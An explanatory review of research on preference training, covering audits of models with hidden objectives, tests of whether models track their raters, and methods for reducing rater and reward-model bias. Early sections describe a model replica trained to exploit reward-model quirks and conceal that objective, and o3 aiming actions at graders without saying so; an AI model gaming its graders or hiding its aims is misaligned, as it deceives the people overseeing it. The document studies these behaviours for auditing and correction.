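The game's training data contained documents that explained the objective, but no such document exists when a model picks up a habit from people's choices. This difference probably matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behavior from documents, where success with the best tool reached up to 87%. Models that had learned from examples of the behavior were harder to investigate, and sparse autoencoders gave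 little help with either kind.

### The open copy of Anthropic's model

Anthropic did not release the model from its game, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public replica from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, a language model counted how many of the quirks each answer exploited, and the answers that exploited the most became the preferred ones. A final round of DPO taught the replica to hide its objective.

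Training on these pairs also made the copy exploit the five held-out quirks more often, while training it only to imitate the high-scoring answers made it exploit them less. The researchers think a flaw in how they filtered the data may explain this, so the difference is weak evidence that DPO in general encourages a model to track its grader.

Having the original model write the user's turn revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the copy after the final round of training.

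It is less clear that the copy tracks reward models in general. When its prompt described a new quirk, the copy was only slightly more likely to adopt it if the text attributed it to a reward model rather than, say, a mathematician, and the margins of error largely overlapped. For Anthropic's original model, this difference grew by 11 points during training. The copy may have learned mostly to act on what its documents described.

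The researchers found one feature inside the copy that was active both when the copy read the documents about quirks and when it added needless decimal places, recommended films or put a country's population in brackets. This suggests that these habits share a mechanism. But in the unmodified Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical writing as well as to machine learning. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They did not run a game with the copy, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

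### A test for human raters

None of these experiments tests whether a model tracks the people who rate it. The simplest test is to vary a cue about the rater and keep the task the same. For example, two prompts could ask for feedback on the same essay, one saying that a historian will rate the feedback and the other that someone with no knowledge of history will. The tester should then measure something that ought not to depend on the rater, such as whether the feedback points out a wrong date. Tone and vocabulary are poor measures, because a good writer adjusts them to the reader. Given how the prompt version of the grader test behaved, this test would do as a first look but not for comparing models.

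A stronger test varies what the raters themselves know. Suppose a developer has 2,000 student essays, half on history and half on biology. Each contains one factual error, which the model recognizes when asked about it directly. (Otherwise the model might overlook an error out of ignorance.) For each essay the developer prepares two reviews, only one of which mentions the error, and assigns raters at random to three groups that all judge the same pairs:

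- The first group gets a list of the errors in the history essays.
- The second group gets a list of the errors in the biology essays.
- The third group gets both lists.

The developer trains one copy of the model on each group's choices and asks all three copies to review new essays. If the first copy reports 80% of the history errors and 50% of the biology errors, and the second does the reverse, then the raters' knowledge has shaped what the copies report. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other way, and the reversal rules out the explanation that errors in one subject are easier to spot. The third copy shows how many errors the model reports when its raters could check everything. If the first two copies instead report errors equally often in both subjects, they have learned a general habit, which may be good or bad. The rerun of Wen and colleagues'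 story experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the grader's knowledge, because the policy gained access to the full story at the same time as the reward model.

The reversal would not yet show that the copies represent their raters, because the first copy might only have learned to mention errors in history essays and stay friendly about biology essays. To check, the developer can use the method of contrastive beliefs. The developer trains one duplicate of the first copy on documents in which history raters have error lists and biology raters don't, and another on documents in which the opposite is true. For comparison, the developer trains two more duplicates on documents in which the lists go to the students who wrote the essays. All the documents make clear that the developer wants every error reported.

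| What the first copy learned | Effect of changing which errors raters can check | Effect of changing which errors students have listed |
|---|---|---|
| To report any error it recognizes | None | None |
| A separate habit for each subject | None | None |
| To give students what they need | Little or none | Leaves out errors the student already has listed |
| To predict what its rater will notice | Reports more of the errors raters can check | Little or none |

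The first round of training is enough to distinguish the top two rows, because only the second row predicts different rates for history and biology. If reporting rises in whichever subject has a list, no matter who holds the list, the documents have probably just drawn attention to errors in that subject.

With 300 new essays per duplicate and reporting rates between 50% and 70%, the margin of error on a difference would be about 8 points, small enough to detect a 30-point effect but not a 5-point one. This margin covers only chance variation in which essays the developer picked, so the developer should also repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary between runs. Before interpreting a lack of change, the developer should check that the duplicates learned what the documents say by asking them who has the lists.

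### What written reasoning and internal probes can add

If the first copy wrote "the rater can't check this" before leaving out a biology error, the developer would have a good idea which belief to test next. The absence of such a remark would be much weaker evidence. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about graders. The rates were also nearly the same for both versions, so they did not reveal the large difference found in the promise experiment.

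Other models also leave out what influenced them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) planted irrelevant cues, such as where an answer came from, in pairs that AI judges had to compare. The judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue, especially on creative writing. Faithfulness also depends on where the cue appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), reasoning was more faithful about a preference in the user's message than about one in text returned by a software tool. Excluding transcripts in which a model seemed to recognize a test hardly changed this result. A developer who plants rater cues should therefore keep them in the same place in every condition, because otherwise a difference in what the models write may reflect only the cue's position.

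Some tools examine a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what it writes. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one fact from that activity. In the essay test, a probe could check whether the model represents the current rater as having an error list. The UK's AI Security Institute used probes and sparse autoencoders in a game about models that deliberately underperform, and found them useful but fragile and easily confused.

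Even a reliable probe shows only that the model contains the information. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, which reveal user traits such as gender. A model that represents such traits could easily represent its rater too, without using that information. According to passages from Anthropic's system card that a reader quoted in the discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work, most of the grader awareness in Claude Fable 5 seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the output. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation.

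To learn whether the representation affects the model's behavior, the developer has to interfere with it. In the essay test, the developer suppresses whatever encodes the rater's knowledge while the first copy reviews biology essays, and separately suppresses an unrelated part of the copy's internal activity as a comparison. If only the first change leads the copy to report more errors, its representation of the rater's knowledge was part of why it had left errors out.

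## What reduces the influence of unstated signals, and at what cost?

Developers can counter raters' habits when they collect choices, turn those choices into labels, or score answers with a reward model. Most remedies use up money or labels, and some also remove preferences that the developer should have kept.

### Changing the questions

Several remedies come from survey practice: asking some questions twice, rewording others, and offering a "no preference" option. Researchers working with preference data, such as Ghafouri and colleagues, have mainly used repeated and reworded questions to measure how consistent raters are. These measurements don't show whether a model trained on better-collected data would behave differently.

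A "no preference" option might reduce the influence of habits such as picking the longer answer when two seem equally good. Suppose raters have a real preference, unrelated to length, on 70% of pairs. On the other 30%, they see no difference but must choose, and they pick the longer answer 80% of the time. The longer answer then wins 59% of all comparisons. At β = 0.1, that would raise the ideal policy's share of long answers to a prompt from 30% to about 94%. If raters could say they had no preference, the longer answer would win only half of the remaining comparisons. However, the developer would lose 30% of the labels, and tired raters could use the option to skip difficult comparisons.

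A single vote doesn't show whether a rater would pick the same answer every time or only 60% of the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody can recover such intermediate levels of reliability for individual labels without repeated judgments or some further assumption. Repeating 1,000 comparisons out of 10,000 adds 10% to the labeling cost and shows how often raters repeat their choices overall, to within about 3 percentage points. To find out which labels are unreliable, the developer would have to repeat nearly all the comparisons several times.

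Clearer criteria don't settle every disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that they disagreed because their clinical frameworks were incompatible, not because they were careless.

Written reasons can reveal that an instruction was unclear. As Wu's experiment suggests, though, they are a poor guide to which labels to trust.

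Developers can also ask raters how sure they are and remove the comparisons they were least sure about. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 comparisons by 227 raters. A Llama model trained with DPO on the remaining comparisons had a win rate of 45.2% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult requests, compared with 43.7% without the filter. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the win rate was slightly lower with the filter (38.7% versus 39.5%), but slightly higher after a correction for length (36.1% versus 35.6%).

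### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang and colleagues got better results by estimating how reliable each rater is. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, needs several votes on each comparison. It assumes that every comparison has one true outcome (A is better, B is better, or they tie) that nobody observes. For each rater, the method estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often that rater votes for A when the truth is a tie.

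The method starts without the true outcomes or the tables, so it estimates both. It uses the current tables to estimate how likely each outcome is, uses those likelihoods to update the tables, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

This can overturn a majority. For example, one rater might be right 90% of the time and two others might each be right 60% of the time, with no ties allowed. The first votes for B and the others vote for A. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If B is better, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, B now has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote.

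The method then gives each comparison a weight in DPO training:

weight = ½ · [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)].

Here H measures disagreement among the raters who expressed a preference, with more reliable raters counting for more, and ranges from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they split evenly. tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from 0, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. At λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

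Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with two language models and three training methods. It improved 32 of 36 scores compared with counting every vote equally, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. For the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. With only the weighting by agreement, the scores were close to those of ordinary DPO.

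The method needs extra votes and also discards more data. It classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, and discarding ties left about a fifth fewer pairs for training. Language models judge both benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be a closer match to those models' preferences.

### Unreliable, or just different?

Assuming one true outcome causes trouble when raters have good reasons to disagree. Suppose 70% of raters always want a brief answer and 30% always want a full one. Even if all of them rate carefully, the method will probably treat brief answers as truly better and the minority as almost always wrong.

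Weighting votes by each rater's estimated error rate may count the minority's votes against them. If a rater who prefers full answers has an estimated error rate of 90%, their vote for the full answer multiplies the odds that the brief one is better by nine. In practice, raters disagree on only some comparisons, so the effect should be weaker.

Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden preference is a statistical summary of conflicting votes and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But DPO still trains on a single winner for each pair. The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to raters who had judged very few comparisons, so a small or newly recruited group could get low scores just because its members had judged so few.

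Weighting raters by how much they agree with one another may strengthen a habit that most of them share. If most raters favor lists, the method will treat a rater who ignores formatting as unreliable.

Before giving a rater less weight, a developer can check whether that rater makes the same choice when a comparison is repeated, and whether other low-scoring raters make similar choices. Careless raters should show neither pattern. Raters who show both probably share a view or a habit, and the developer then has to decide whether the model should learn it.

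Another option is to model raters separately. A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry formula gives each rater j two extra numbers:

P(rater j picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c_j + k_j · (r_A − r_B)))).

If A is always the answer on the left, c_j measures the rater's lean toward the left, and k_j measures how closely the rater's choices follow the scores. This separates a position habit from a judgment of the answers, but all raters still share the same scores. To represent different tastes, each rater needs their own scores, or a learned set of numbers like the ones Deng and colleagues used.

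Modeling raters separately requires many labels per person and a record of who made each choice, which public datasets usually lack. Lamparth and colleagues describe a dataset of expert preferences whose released labels omit the estimates made for each expert, so later users can't recover them. Even with perfect models of every rater, the developer must decide whose taste to follow for a new user who has rated nothing.

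### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer who uses someone else's reward model can't collect its labels again, and adding counterfactual training data or relabeling pairs requires more training. *One Bias After Another* therefore tests a correction that can be applied to a finished reward model without retraining it. The paper studies four recent reward models near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model.

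Biases persisted in all five reward models. When two answers were equally wrong, every model scored the one stated plainly higher than the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The position of the correct option also affected the scores. Several newer models were biased against wordy answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length, while the older model was biased toward them.

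To see how the correction works, start with the last step of a reward model. By then it has turned the answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its final layer converts this list into a score. To find the direction in which hedging moves h, the researchers took the average list for answers with a hedge and subtracted the average list for the same answers without one. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it p. The corrected list is

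h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction. Suppose an answer lies 2 units along it and the final layer deducts half a point per unit. The correction gives back 1 point. Every answer now has a value of zero in that direction, so the final layer can't reward or penalize it.

This worked fairly well for hedging and length, and the position bias shrank in three of the five reward models. The researchers also applied the length correction when each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to each math problem. The average link between length and score nearly disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

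Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and 69.3% with all the corrections applied. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more. It doesn't rule out smaller losses, which might still matter to developers because 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the leaderboard.

A full-strength correction can also remove useful information. The researchers tested how well each reward model matched stated confidence to correctness. For one Skywork model, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength correction did no harm. A developer therefore has to tune the correction for each reward model, which requires some questions with known answers.

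To test for sycophancy, the researchers used questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this rate, but it also reduced desirable agreement with users who were right or had some other drawback. The reward models seem to represent agreement with correct users and agreement with incorrect users in much the same way.

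The reward models also favored or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them. The researchers expect this bias, too, to be hard to remove with a simple correction, because a model's style is closely tied to what it writes.

### Scoring-time corrections compared

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ask what score an answer would get if it matched its rival in length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt. They find the reward model's neurons whose activity follows these features most closely, less than 2% of the total, and hold each at its median value while the model scores an answer.

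The comparison method is an older correction that estimates the part of each score that depends on length and subtracts it. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
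| GRM | Subtract length effect | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Hold neurons at median | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Subtract length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Hold neurons at median | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the length effect made FsfairX far better on hard pairs and far worse on easy ones, so it mostly replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones. Holding neurons at their median values avoided this reversal but changed little, and it made FsfairX slightly worse on hard pairs. The neuron correction had better results after training, raising a Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% when GRM labeled the training data.

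*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only the reward model's final layer. The method first identifies which internal patterns correspond to named features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It then prepares an edit to reduce each feature's influence, limiting how much the edit may lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. Given a new dataset, it picks the edits for the features that affect scores most. This step needs the answers and their scores but no preference labels.

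Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 56.8%. On a test built from LMArena votes that conflict with style, BiasReducer's average gain was 18 points. These gains are much larger than those from holding neurons at their medians, but the two papers used different reward models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

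Higher accuracy on hard pairs can also come from overcorrection, as the table shows. This is less likely for BiasReducer because its edits have to preserve accuracy on ordinary pairs, and because policies trained with an edited reward model were less wordy and less sycophantic, while an AI judge rated their quality about the same. The drop in sycophancy seems to conflict with *One Bias After Another*, but the two studies may have measured different things, since a policy can flatter people less without getting better at telling when a user is wrong.

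### When one bias replaces another

Correcting the reward bias for one feature can strengthen the bias for another, even when the correction works as intended. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and it is a risk for every remedy that targets a single feature.

Suppose answers differ in length and in how confident they sound. Measure both in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The reward model adds a points per unit of length and b points per unit of confidence. If both features follow bell curves, the ideal policy shifts the averages to

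length = (a + ρb)/β and confidence = (b + ρa)/β.

Each feature's shift depends partly on the reward for the other. Let a = b = β = 0.1, and let ρ = −0.5, which means that longer answers tend to hedge more.

| | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With the length bonus | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| After removing it | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the length bonus doubles the shift in confidence, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The bonus had held confidence down by favoring long answers, which hedge more. If longer answers instead sounded more confident, removing the bonus would lower confidence.

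A standard test of the reward model can't show which will happen. It scores a fixed set of answers, and it would correctly show that length no longer earns a bonus. But the side effect depends on ρ, which comes from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even when the reward model, correction and test results are the same, differences in the starting model alone can lead to four different outcomes, from a clean improvement to lower quality.

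In their main experiment, they trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeated each setting four times.

| Penalty | Average length | Stated confidence | Accuracy on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed. The penalty clearly caused the damage elsewhere, but perhaps not by making the model more confident. Accuracy there fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and pressure to be brief might have made the answers worse in some other way. The penalty was also severe. If the reward model's scores can still be read as Bradley–Terry scores, 8 points correspond to odds of about 3,000 to 1.

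Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length correction from the RM-Bench comparison. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

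Their proposed remedy is to test what a policy does with the corrected reward model:

- Use the reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction, along with whether the answers are right.
- Report how much the correction changes the spread of scores, which matters to training as much as β does.
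- If quality falls, try weaker corrections. If one of them helps, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

This takes more computing than scoring a fixed test set, and it can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures. It also requires a separate measure of quality, but developers use preference training largely for qualities that, unlike accuracy on trivia questions, can't be checked against known answers.

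### Do AI judges solve the problem?

Replacing raters with an AI judge removes the effects of fatigue and personal circumstances, but AI judges have often favored bold text, flattery and whichever answer comes first more than people do. They can also pass on hidden traits to a model built from the same base model.

Some of an AI judge's habits are easier to correct than a human rater's. AI labels cost less than a cent each, so a developer can show the judge every pair in both orders to cancel a simple bias toward the first position. Doing the same with people would double a much larger cost. However, showing both orders does not correct a preference for bold text.

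AI judges can also help find flaws in a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which an AI judge compared rewritten answers to check the reward model from their length experiment. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favored 10 that the judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. This kind of audit can't find a habit that the judge and the reward model share.

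A correction designed for one source of labels may not suit another. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, a correction raised true reward by 0.14 points when they fitted it to one set of answers and lowered it by 0.10 when they fitted it to another. They therefore advise developers to fit and test corrections on both human and AI judgments.

Switching from human raters to AI judges replaces one set of habits with another, and whether that is an improvement depends on the feature. A developer can test each feature by having people and the AI judge compare the same pairs of answers, with each pair differing only in that feature. If both rate answers lower for needless jargon, the judge can take over comparisons where jargon is the main difference. If the judge rates flattering answers higher and people don't, people should keep judging answers that differ in flattery.
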